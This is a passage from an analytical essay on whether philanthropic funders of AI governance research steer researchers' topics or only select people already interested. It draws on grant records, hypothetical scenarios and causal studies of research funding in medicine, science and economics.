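These percentages leave out professors whose funding is unknown. Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify 16 of the 49 professors with an AI ethics paper, so the true share with direct company funding could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 had any, to 71%, if all of them did. The figures also show no sign that companies favoured ethics researchers, because the share among all AI professors with known funding was also 58% (48 out of 83).

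Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need company money will adapt their research to attract it, and that this can happen without any company intending it. This is plausible, but their count doesn't test it. They did not compare the topics of funded and unfunded professors, or anyone's topics before and after a grant, and they counted professors as funded if they had received even one award at any point in their careers.

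Later work often repeats the count without adding to it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) cites it as evidence that industry may shape research through funding. The review sorted 164 conference papers by theme and found governance in 94 and fairness in 71, but did not connect the themes to the papers' funders. Klinger and colleagues compared the topics of company and university research and found company research narrower and more focused on deep learning. Like Strauss and colleagues, they compared researchers' employers rather than their grants.

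### A model from climate research

The sociologist Justin Farrell's study of organizations sceptical of climate change, published online in late 2015, came closer to what is needed. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), Farrell mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organizations and collected everything those organizations had written about climate change from 1993 to 2013, a total of 40,785 texts. Farrell used a topic model to compare the texts of organizations with and without corporate funding, and found that the two groups emphasized different themes. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, a later study, correctly treats this result as a correlation, since companies may have paid organizations that already wrote what the companies liked.

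Repeating the study for AI governance would first require a list of organizations that does not depend on who funds them. A list drawn from AI safety databases would include too few organizations that had not received money from Coefficient Giving. *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy* (Farrell, 2019) used a more balanced list of 116 organizations, 54% of which had received money from ExxonMobil or Koch family foundations, and the rest served as a comparison group. For AI governance, the comparison group would have to include organizations that study present harms, as well as any that study catastrophic risk with other funders' money. Otherwise the analyst could not tell whether a difference between the groups came from the funder or from the subject studied.

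The next step is to collect texts from before the first grant. This is impossible for organizations like Epoch AI, which received money from Open Philanthropy within months of starting. For older organizations, the analyst would need to find archived copies of their websites and record funding year by year. A single yes-or-no label for each organization, as in Farrell's 2019 study, would group texts from before a grant with those from after it.

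Matching names is hard because the same organization can appear under different names. In 2019 Farrell used software to find the names of people and organizations in more than three million words of writing about philanthropy, and accepted only exact or nearly exact matches with the names of climate sceptics. This is a sensible way to avoid false matches, but it would fail to connect "Open Philanthropy" with "Coefficient Giving", or "GovAI" with "Centre for the Governance of AI". The analyst would have to list equivalent names by hand and decide whether Good Ventures counts as the same funder as Open Philanthropy.

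The number of organizations could also be too small. The later climate study combined funding records with its collection of think tank texts, but missing funding data left only 14 observations. With 14 observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so even a fairly strong link between money and topics could go undetected.

No published study appears to have linked grants to publications in this way for the philanthropic funders of AI governance research. Such a study could show how much grantees' topics differ from other researchers', and whether they differed before the first grant. It would need to treat publication dates carefully, because a paper from 2024 may report work that began in 2022. Even if the grant clearly came first, the funder may have chosen someone who was already changing topics.

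## Do funders lead researchers or follow them?

Even complete records of every grant and paper would not settle whether funders lead researchers or follow them. A researcher's existing interests can affect both which grants they win and which topics they write about, so funding and topics can be correlated even if the money changed nobody's work. This is called *confounding*, where two things are linked wholly or partly because a third affects both.

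### Three ways to reach 54%

In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers each publish one paper a year. Forty are interested in catastrophic risk and work on it, and the other 60 study present harms. A funder then starts making grants only for work on catastrophic risk. Some years later, an analyst finds that the topic's share of the field's papers has risen from 40% to 54%.

Selection could have produced that rise without anyone changing topic. In this scenario, the funder supports 30 of the 40 people already working on catastrophic risk, and half of the 70 unfunded researchers leave the field because money is short. The unfunded researchers who stay include 5 who work on catastrophic risk and 30 who work on present harms. The field now has 65 people, and 35 of them (54%) work on catastrophic risk.

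Steering could also have produced this result. If nobody leaves, but 14 of the 60 people studying present harms switch to catastrophic risk because that is where the grants are, then 54 out of 100 people study catastrophic risk.

Or there could be a common cause. An outside event, such as the release of ChatGPT, persuades the same 14 people to switch before the funder has made any grants. The share is again 54 out of 100, and it would have been the same without the funder.

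| | Before | Selection | Steering | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on catastrophic risk | 40 | 35 | 54 | 54 |
| Researchers on present harms | 60 | 30 | 46 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| Share on catastrophic risk | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| People who changed topic | – | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| When they changed | – | – | After the funder offered grants | Before any grants |

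Topic share can't distinguish these cases, but a head count can identify selection, because in that case the field has lost 35 people. Even the number working on catastrophic risk has fallen, from 40 to 35, a drop that shares alone don't show. Real fields also gain newcomers, who can hide such losses in the totals, so the analyst should track individuals as well.

Individual histories also show whether people changed topic. If 14 people switched, selection cannot be the whole explanation, but steering or a common cause could explain the switches. To distinguish between those two, the analyst needs dates and, ideally, some evidence of why each person switched.

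Comparing funded researchers with unfunded ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the funder makes 30 grants in each case, all for work on catastrophic risk, and under steering 14 of them go to the people who switched. Under selection, 5 of the 35 unfunded researchers (14%) work on catastrophic risk, compared with 24 of 70 (34%) under either steering or a common cause. The gap between funded and unfunded researchers is therefore widest, at 86 percentage points, under selection, where nobody changed topic.

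### Selection can still narrow a field

Funders can change a field even when they only follow researchers' interests, so showing that they follow does not answer the critics. In the selection case, the funder changed no one's interests, but its grants still raised the topic share of catastrophic risk by 14 percentage points, as much as under steering. Without the funder, half of the 100 researchers would have left, leaving 20 on catastrophic risk and 30 on present harms, and the share would have stayed at 40%.

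However, in the selection case, the grants took nobody away from present harms. Thirty people study present harms, the same number as without the funder, and the grants kept 15 extra people in the field. Under steering, the grants reduced the number studying present harms from 60 to 46.

The funder's effect looks worse when compared with that of a philanthropist who has no preference about topics. Such a philanthropist might have given 12 of the 30 grants to people working on catastrophic risk and 18 to people working on present harms, in proportion to their numbers. If half of the unfunded researchers in each group then left, 26 people would remain on catastrophic risk and 39 on present harms. By this comparison, the funder's preference left the field with nine fewer researchers on present harms.

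The right comparison depends on the complaint. Critics who say the money drew people away from present harms are comparing the field with one that had no such funder. Others say philanthropists spent their money on the wrong things, which compares the funder with a different one. This second complaint may be reasonable, but it is about how donors should choose, and evidence that researchers changed topics would not settle it.

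A defender could also reply that the people who left might have found other funding. If other funders had kept 20 of the 30 departing researchers working on present harms, the field would have had 85 people, 35 of them (41%) working on catastrophic risk, and almost all of the narrowing would have disappeared. This reply is plausible for professors with permanent jobs, but less so for people on short contracts. Humanity AI's $500 million came too late to help in the field's early years.

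To test the reply, an analyst would have to find out what happened to the people who left, which is difficult. A law professor might stop publishing on AI governance but continue to study discrimination by employers in journals that the analyst's search doesn't cover. The analyst could fairly count this as a loss to the field, but not to research on discrimination.

Selection can also happen at the start of a career. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that its early AI grants went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres because the field was so small. One went to the training programme now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Most applicants presumably wanted to work on AI safety already, so this doesn't show that the programme changed their plans.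 But MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so the people who set its admission criteria influence who gets a start in the field. Governance fellowships can have the same effect.

### Which came first, the grant or the paper?

Whether a grant came before or after a paper is weak evidence of whether the funder led or followed. A paper can come before the grant even when the funder steered the research, and after it even when the funder only selected work the researcher already planned to do.

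Researchers write with future grants in mind. In its request for proposals in AI governance, Coefficient Giving asked whether applicants had a history of managing similar projects, and it expected most successful research projects to have a leader with a good research record. It also wanted organizations seeking general support to have plans close to their past successful work. Applicants therefore have a reason to publish on a suitable subject before they apply. Suppose a researcher reads the call in October 2024, publishes a paper on licensing AI models in March 2025 to build a reputation, and wins a grant in September. The prospect of funding led the researcher to write the paper, even though it was published before the grant was awarded.

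Funders learn about research plans long before researchers publish the results. Coefficient Giving suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the first form, assuming they already had a plan, and estimated that the full proposal would take two to six hours. If a researcher designs a study in January 2024, wins a grant for it that December and publishes it in early 2026, the grant comes more than a year before the paper but has no effect on its topic.

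Grant renewals make it even harder to tell from dates whether funders lead researchers or follow them. Open Philanthropy funded GovAI so often from 2020 to early 2025 that almost any paper GovAI published in those years came after one grant and before another.

Muehlhauser's 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's governance grants begins with a case from nuclear policy that has the same ambiguity. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. Ash Carter and other members presented their findings to US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Later that year the senators introduced the law that paid for dismantling thousands of those weapons. Nunn said that the report had an "astounding effect". But a footnote quotes Carter's recollection that the senators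 and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The grant may have improved the law or sped it up, but the senators might have proposed something like it anyway.

Dates are more useful for ruling out steering by funders than for proving it. If a researcher changed topic before learning that money for the new topic existed or was likely to exist, the money didn't cause the change. Because it matters when the researcher learned of the opportunity, an analyst should look for the dates of the call for proposals, the first contact with the funder and the earliest draft of the research plan. The award date in a grant record is a poor substitute for these.

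### Evidence that funders follow

Funders' accounts of how their grants originated are more direct evidence than dates, but funders have reasons to present themselves favorably.

Muehlhauser's statement that grantees need not care about transformative AI is one piece of evidence that funders follow researchers. In the 2020 account, he also lists governance work he had found helpful, whether or not Open Philanthropy had paid for it, such as data on the AI workforce and writing on how countries can compete over AI without causing accidents. He hopes to fund more work of this kind. A funder that points to existing work and offers to pay for more of it is following, at least in part. But funders could still influence what researchers study without changing their motives. Someone with no interest in transformative AI might switch from studying hiring software to studying computer chips because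 there is money for research on chips.

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund made fewer grants in AI policy and governance than in technical work because it didn't receive many policy applications. The manager didn't think this was clearly bad, because policy already had many good organizations where people could work without needing their own grants. On this account, the fund's mix of grants followed the mix of applications. However, people decide where to apply partly by guessing what a funder likes. For example, a researcher planning a study of biased hiring software might never think of applying to a fund named after the long-term future. The manager added that the fund's link with effective altruism made it difficult to publicize its policy grants, so the public record may understate the fund's interest in policy.

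In a November 2024 forum post, *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2024) tried to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's team for catastrophic risks did and didn't fund. Like most funders, the team declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, for many reasons. Sometimes it liked the work but thought another funder would suit it better. The absence of grants for a topic is therefore poor evidence that the staff thought the topic unimportant. Muehlhauser also wrote that the team had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Like the funder's support for both sides of the dispute over biological attacks, this shows openness about conclusions more than about topics. Because the team was unsure which risks were most worrying or what to do about them, most of its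 AI money had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, with less for advocacy of particular measures.

In the discussion under that post, Muehlhauser wrote that the governance team had spent years looking for right-of-centre groups to work on catastrophic AI risk. Other donors had millions of dollars available for such groups, perhaps tens of millions, but the team had found only a few promising opportunities. A critic argued that Good Ventures' limited interest in right-of-centre work had discouraged founders. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some advocacy of this kind, but thought this shouldn't affect people's actions much because other donors would pay. Both could be partly right, since money can't attract people who don't know about it. Either way, the case suggests that available funding is sometimes not enough to produce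 a kind of work.

### Evidence that funders lead

Coefficient Giving's request for proposals in AI governance, which listed six subject areas, is the clearest public example of a funder naming topics in advance. Coefficient Giving said it would consider exceptional proposals outside those areas if they were relevant to catastrophic risk, and it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. But it also said that familiarity with its general perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances, and it published a longer list of research it would find valuable.

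Successful applicants could then "clarify and evolve" their proposals with the grantmaker handling their case. This can change a project a lot, because grantmakers may ask for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, or make later payments depend on milestones. So even a grant that began with an application may not fund what the applicant first had in mind.

In October 2024 Open Philanthropy reported that the call had drawn more strong applications than its staff could keep up with, and it raised the standard for inviting full proposals. About a year later, however, Muehlhauser's team wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. The gaps included policy work in neglected countries, a better system for reporting AI incidents, and technology for checking whether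 countries comply with AI treaties.

These two reports are compatible. Many people wanted to do governance work that the funder considered good, but their ideas didn't match the funder's list of priorities very well. A funder that only followed researchers would have picked the best applications and done nothing more.

Instead, Coefficient Giving moved towards what it calls "active grantmaking". Its staff work out what project or organization would fill a gap, then search for a suitable founder and persuade that person to take the money and build it. They reshape the plan to fit the founder's strengths and views. This takes much more staff time than assessing applications, and Coefficient Giving closed the governance call in January 2026 to free up some of that time.

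In September 2026, Coefficient Giving turned its search for founders into a public campaign called Project Tailwind. *About Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, direct outreach, pitch days and workshops, and directs readers to a list of initiatives. According to the funder's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can propose ideas that aren't on the list, but it automatically filters out submissions not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. The funding offered ranges from $200,000 for developing an idea to more than $200 million for an organization with a strong record. In effect, Coefficient Giving sets the broad subject and gives founders some choice within it.

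Berger's letter describes this shift as a difficult balance. Berger, the chief executive, wrote that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants required staff to recruit a founder or more or less create an organization before there was anything to fund. But Berger also warned against thinking that the funder has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". We can't tell from this warning how often staff avoid doing so.

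According to the same letter, a detailed call for technical AI safety research helped raise Coefficient Giving's grants in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The call's list of research directions may have led most applicants to change their plans, or the call may have found people who already wanted to do the work and lacked money, which would be selection. The grant total would be the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the funder led the field.

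Coefficient Giving also names topics outside catastrophic risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries, with an expected budget of $10–30 million. That's only 1–3% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. Still, an analyst can't treat all of Coefficient Giving's AI calls as invitations to study catastrophic risk.

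The documents show that Coefficient Giving chooses the broad subject of its grants, and that since late 2025 it has also put more effort into deciding which organizations should exist. They are much weaker evidence for the critics' claim that its money drew researchers away from present harms, partly because a recruitment campaign in 2026 can't explain why someone changed topic in 2022. Muehlhauser's team said it had recruited founders several times before, but it didn't say how many or for what.

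The critics' charge also requires that at least some of the recruits had studied present harms, or would probably have done so without the funding. In announcing Project Tailwind, however, Coefficient Giving said that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. If an engineer leaves one of those companies to found an organization that audits AI models, the engineer has changed jobs because of the money, but research on discrimination has lost nobody.

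The documents also have different purposes. Posts that recruit founders and grantmakers make the funder's role sound large because that makes the jobs attractive. Muehlhauser's forum post answered complaints about the funder's power, so he had a reason to emphasize grantees' independence. It would therefore be better to look at individual grants.

### Coding grants by who started them

An analyst could take a sample of grant records and record who initiated each piece of work. Five codes would probably be enough:

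- **Recipient:** the recipient proposed work that the funder had not requested.
- **Call:** the recipient answered a public call that named the subject.
- **Joint:** the recipient applied, and the funder then changed the plan substantially.
- **Funder:** the funder defined the work and looked for someone to do it.
- **Unknown:** the available evidence doesn't show where the idea came from.

Analysts should code a project's subject separately from its scale, because a funder can persuade an organization to do much more of what it already does. Five grants that Coefficient Giving has described show why. None is a typical governance grant, but they are unusually well documented.

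| Grant | Who chose the subject? | Who proposed the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| The programme that became MATS, $250,000 | Recipient: students thought that such a programme should exist | Unknown |
| Redwood Research, over $70 million | Probably recipient: the grant expands an established research programme | Joint: grantmakers encouraged a bigger plan |
| Epoch AI, $68 million | Unknown: the grant adds economics to Epoch AI's existing work | Joint: grantmakers encouraged a bigger plan |
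| Resolution, $160 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, $10 million | Unknown | Unknown |

Even a detailed account of a grant can omit who proposed the idea. Coefficient Giving reported that it approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation, but not whether Tsimerman or a grantmaker suggested the institute.

The five grants total about $308 million if Redwood's is counted as $70 million. Recipients chose, or probably chose, the subject for $70.25 million of that (23%). Who chose it for the other 77% is unknown, so the funder could have chosen the subject for anywhere from 0% to 77% of the money. Leaving out the unknown grants would put the funder's share at 0%, which looks precise but reflects the missing information.

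A good study would sample grants at random from each year's records, and perhaps include all of the largest ones, since they account for so much of the money. Two people would independently code where the idea for each grant came from, using the grant page, announcements by both sides and, where possible, the first application and the final proposal. They would also ask the grantmaker and the recipient separately, because people often remember a shared idea as their own. If each credits the other, or both name the same person, the answer is fairly trustworthy.

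Grants that the coders can't classify would probably add more uncertainty than sampling error. Suppose the coders can classify every grant in a random sample of 100, and 30 are funder-initiated. The usual 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. If the coders instead find 30 funder-initiated grants, 30 of other kinds and 40 that they can't classify, the share in the sample could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, even before accounting for sampling error.

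A high share of funder-initiated grants would show that the funder doesn't just wait for proposals. It wouldn't show that the recipients changed topic, since they might already have been planning similar work. A low share would be only weak evidence against the critics, because the sample includes only successful proposals. Suppose a funder receives 100 unsolicited proposals on catastrophic risk and 100 on present harms, and funds 20 from the first group and none from the second. Coders would find that recipients had initiated every grant, even though the funder's preferences had determined the mix of topics.

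The coding is more useful if the analyst also records what each recipient's staff worked on before the grant. A funder-initiated grant used to hire people away from research on discrimination or surveillance would be a plausible example of steering. If a large random sample contained almost no such grants, the claim that funders recruited people away from research on present harms would look weak, although researchers could still have changed topics on their own to improve their chances of funding.

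## What have causal studies of research funding found in other fields?

No one appears to have measured how many AI governance researchers changed subject because of funding. Economists and research-policy specialists have tried to measure this in medicine, physics, engineering and economics. They mostly find that established researchers change their subject only slightly for a grant, but also that researchers may change subject to seek funding they never receive.

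### The price of a change of direction

The most direct estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost any topic in health research. The NIH also issues targeted calls, each with its own scientific aims and budget. One such call was for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body.

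The calls are a useful test because NIH staff choose the subjects. Staff told Myers that Congress presses for work on particular diseases, and that staff also use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants.

To measure how far each scientist would have to move to answer a call, Myers compared the call with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. The algorithm gives every topic in a document a weight and then adds up the products:

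similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics of (weight in a × weight in b)

A topic gets more weight if it appears often in the document, and less if it is common in the literature as a whole. If two documents use their shared topics equally heavily, a topic found in 1 in 1,000 documents adds ten times as much similarity as one found in 1 in 100.

Myers then paired every scientist with every call, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and recorded whether the scientist applied. Scientists applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. Myers used a statistical model to estimate how this rate changed with similarity and with the call's total funding.

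A bigger pot attracts more rivals, which deters some applicants and makes money look less attractive than it is. To account for this, Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying, added up the predictions to estimate how many rivals a scientist would expect, and included that number in the model. In one version of the model, raising similarity by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) added 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairs. Raising the pot by one standard deviation added 4.1, or 2.4 without the adjustment for competition.

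Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money makes up for a less familiar subject. Myers found that a scientist would want about four times as much expected NIH funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to past work. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the figure at an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract has no dollar amount.

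One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and has three possible next projects, all still in virology. They range from one standard deviation closer than average to one standard deviation further away: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a vaccine for a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses.

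Myers also examined the question using award sizes. If scientists can choose freely between competitions, the one that demands more adjustment has to offer more money to attract them. Awards from targeted calls were about 8% larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area, and about 22% larger when Myers compared awards received by the same scientist. This premium could overstate switching costs, because the NIH uses targeted calls for neglected subjects. If scientists dislike those subjects for other reasons, part of the premium would compensate them for that.

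Switching topics is hard partly because it can require new equipment, and single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000. Scientists' specialized knowledge, preferences about their work and ties to colleagues also make switching harder. In *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, Alnor (2026) studied nearly a million biomedical publications and found that teams with more experience of a topic were more likely to write highly cited papers on it. This is a correlation, but it suggests another reason for scientists to stay with their topics.

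Targeted money can still have an effect, despite Myers's result. A call needs only a few applicants out of many thousands of scientists, so it can fill up without getting the typical scientist to change direction. Most applicants will already work on related subjects. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call's subject raises the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. NIH calls therefore seem to work largely by finding people already close to the subject, and only to a smaller extent by steering others toward it.

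### Do researchers stay with the new subject?

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, followed 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Some had thematic grants, whose aims the funding agency had set, and others had grants for projects they had designed themselves. Madsen and Nielsen matched similar scientists from the two groups and compared the topics of their publications before, during and after the grant.

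Scientists with thematic grants changed their topics more. But when the funding ended, both groups tended to drift back towards their original interests.

The drift back is modest evidence of steering, because scientists who changed subject for the money would have less reason to stay with the new one after the money ran out than scientists who had already decided to change. But scientists who had chosen their own projects showed the same drift, which suggests that any grant can lead to a temporary change of subject. Matching also can't rule out that people who sought thematic grants were already more willing to change subject.

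Researchers in Norway and Switzerland changed topics less. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open grants. The comparison with open grants matters because research topics change even when nobody targets them, according to an abstract for the project, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of that change to the funder.

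The British and Scandinavian–Swiss results may differ because the programmes differ. RoRI found that funders use the label "targeted" for schemes with very different aims and designs.

RoRI also found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus than the same researchers' work as a whole. If a researcher publishes ten papers, and only the two funded by the grant are on the funder's subject, then all of the papers acknowledging the grant are on that subject, but only 20% of the researcher's work is. An analyst who collects papers through acknowledgements will therefore tend to overestimate how far researchers have shifted toward the funder's subject.

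*Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap when it compared health funding in the European Union and the United States. The EU's collaborative health programmes issue calls for research on subjects policymakers have chosen. Most of the NIH schemes in the comparison, like the European Research Council's grants, rely more on scientists' own proposals. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues trained a text classifier on project descriptions they had sorted by hand, then used it to sort 26,510 projects into five levels: basic biomedical research, treatment, diagnosis and screening, population health, and health policy and management.

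Between 2008–2014 and 2015–2021, the EU's strategic programmes moved markedly towards diagnosis, population health and health systems. The European Research Council's life science grants and two of the NIH schemes were more stable and funded mainly basic research. But the EU programmes' publications changed less than their project descriptions, and basic biomedical research remained central to the publications.

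Applicants may have written proposals to suit the call and then carried on much as before. Projects on patient care may also have needed a lot of basic research, or published it more readily. The study can't separate these explanations. It is also weaker causal evidence than the other studies because it compares whole programmes without following the same scientists with and without the money. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a grant's stated purpose as a measure of what the grant changed.

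### Applicants who didn't get the money

The result that most complicates measuring steering comes from a study of the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) examined the foundation's calls for work on subjects it wanted to strengthen. They compared successful applicants, rejected applicants and similar researchers who had not applied, using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

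Applicants' research moved closer to the subject of the call than non-applicants' research did. But rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as successful ones, and differences in how much they published did not explain this.

These results suggest that receiving the money made little difference to the direction of research, although the call might have made a large one. To apply, researchers had to read about the subject, design a project and perhaps find collaborators, and some may have continued without the grant. If so, the prospect of money would have steered their research. But applicants may have applied because they were already moving towards the subject, which would be selection. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to know which explanation is right.

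The result also shows that comparing funded and unfunded applicants could be misleading. If a call for proposals shifts every applicant's research by the same amount, the comparison gives an effect of zero.

### Grants with no subject attached

Many AI governance grants are general support. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, studied a similar kind of grant by surveying professors at major American research universities. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant of random size and length, usable for any research project, would change their work. The options were to take more risks, work faster, pursue projects less related to their current work, enlarge existing projects, or improve accuracy.

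Myers and Tham assigned the grants at random and nobody had to apply, so selection cannot explain the differences in the strategies professors chose. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% altered the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1–2 percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore.

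Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design matters more for who seeks it than for what recipients do with it. This fits Open Philanthropy's claim that it gave grantees wide freedom. However, the grants in the survey were hypothetical and one-time, so the professors, unlike a think tank, did not have to worry about renewal.

### Economists and the flagged words

In early 2025 the US government began screening federal research grants for language it disliked. News organizations reported that agencies had lists of flagged words, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". By January 2026 the National Science Foundation had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants.

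In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) treated this as a natural experiment, an event that changes funding for reasons unrelated to researchers' interests. They collected 28,081 economics working papers dated from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists circulate working papers before journals review them, so their dates are much closer to the time of writing than journal dates are.

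Rohner and colleagues first searched the papers' abstracts for 197 flagged words. Many of these words also have unrelated meanings in economics, where "equity" may mean shares in a company, so the researchers used a language model to classify whether each word referred to gender, race or the environment. They checked its classifications against the subject codes that economists give their own papers. Of the papers that the model linked to gender, 35% had the code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3% of other papers.

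They then divided American universities by the federal government's share of their research spending. A paper counted as highly exposed if at least half of its authors worked at universities above the median. The estimate is:

effect = (change at more dependent universities) − (change at less dependent universities)

In an invented example, if the share of papers using flagged words in these contexts fell from 12% to 10% at the more dependent universities and rose from 12% to 12.5% at the others, the effect would be −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 percentage points.

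The real estimate was also a fall of 2.5 points, with a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A simpler before-and-after version gave a fall of 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.025. A change of this size is substantial because only 10.7% of all the papers used a flagged word in one of these contexts.

Several explanations could produce such a fall, and Rohner and colleagues tested them in turn.

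| Explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of grants | The fall disappears without papers that acknowledge federal money | The fall remains |
| National political climate | Less dependent US universities also cut back, compared with British ones | No change when classified by paper |
| Universities' own policies | The fall shrinks after accounting for actions such as closing diversity offices | Almost no difference |
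| Fear of future losses | The fall is larger at dependent universities, even in papers without federal money | Consistent with the estimates |

The papers without federal money matter most here, because they had no current grant that the government could cancel, and the government does not control the content of working papers. Only 17.7% of the American papers acknowledged any federal agency, so a study that compared only grant holders with everyone else would have missed much of this response.

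Rohner and colleagues reasonably call it self-censorship, but the paper cannot fully separate the economists' possible motives. The economists could have been protecting their own chances of future grants, protecting their universities, or responding to what they thought administrators wanted.

The fall is also harder to separate from the political climate than the table suggests. When Rohner and colleagues classified economists by their own university before 2025, instead of by the team behind each paper, the gap between more and less dependent American universities shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Economists at less dependent American universities also fell 2.3 points behind British economists, though that estimate was not significant either. These figures are consistent with a response across the whole country.

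The evidence that economists changed their words is stronger than the evidence that they changed their subjects. Papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment accounted for about half of the estimated fall, but that part was not statistically significant on its own. Economists at the more dependent universities used fewer flagged words about the environment, while the share of their papers on the subject hardly changed, so some may have described the same research differently.

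The share of money that came from the federal government predicted the response better than the amount did. When Rohner and colleagues included both, a higher share went with a larger fall, but a higher amount did not. If philanthropy works the same way, a small think tank with one donor could be more responsive than a university that receives far more money from that donor.

### Would AI governance researchers move more easily?

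These estimates probably apply best to AI governance professors with permanent jobs, and least well to people choosing their first subject. Myers's method requires a record of earlier papers. The NIH applicants he studied had received their first major NIH grant about eight years before applying, on average, and fewer than one in five applicants to targeted calls counted as new investigators. A graduate student who has published nothing on hiring software gives up very little by writing about the licensing of AI models instead.

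A field can therefore change substantially even if few established researchers switch topics. Suppose 50 people study catastrophic risk and 50 study present harms, and funding persuades two of the second group to switch. Over the next few years, 100 newcomers arrive. They would have split evenly between the topics, but fellowships lead 60 to choose catastrophic risk and 40 to choose present harms. Catastrophic risk now has 112 of the 200 researchers (56%), compared with 100 (50%) without the funding. Newcomers account for 10 of the 12 extra people, but a study of established researchers would find only that 4% of those working on present harms had switched.

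Governance researchers also need less new equipment when they change topics. A lawyer who moves from privacy to AI licensing doesn't have to replace a laboratory and can still use much of their legal training. Researchers in a young field have less of the experience that Alnor found valuable in medicine, so a newcomer has less catching up to do.

How large a grant must be to make a researcher switch subject also depends on their other funding options. A scientist who ignores an NIH call can still enter an open competition. Suppose a researcher would give up $150,000 in grant money to avoid switching subject, and an open competition is worth $100,000 to them after allowing for the chance of failure. A targeted grant then has to be worth more than $250,000. Without the open competition, it only has to be worth more than $150,000. Someone whose job depends on the grant might accept even less.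 Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, notes that some researchers in other fields need grants to keep working, and many people at AI governance think tanks are probably in that position.

The British finding that researchers return to their earlier subjects when funding ends may not apply to newcomers, who have no earlier subject to return to. It also may not apply to organizations whose grants are renewed every few years, because their funding may never end.

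There are also good reasons to expect smaller effects in AI governance. Many people enter the field because they already worry about catastrophic risk, so funders select people with that concern more than they steer their work. Others have skills that law firms, governments or AI companies would pay for, which makes it easier to refuse a grant they don't like. Job insecurity may also matter less than expected, since junior economists did not respond noticeably more than senior ones, although their jobs were presumably less secure. The economists also faced a government that was cancelling grants and freezing whole universities' funding. A foundation that declines to renew a grant is a milder threat, at least for anyone with another source of income.

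The subject's popularity could matter as much as any of this. NIH staff use calls partly for areas that scientists neglect, so the agency has to pay people to work on subjects few wanted to study. Catastrophic risk from AI may have been neglected in this way in 2018, but after ChatGPT many people wanted to work on it. A funder would then have spent less to recruit each of them, and more of them would have worked on it without the funder.

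## Which events and data could separate funder influence from researcher interest in AI governance?

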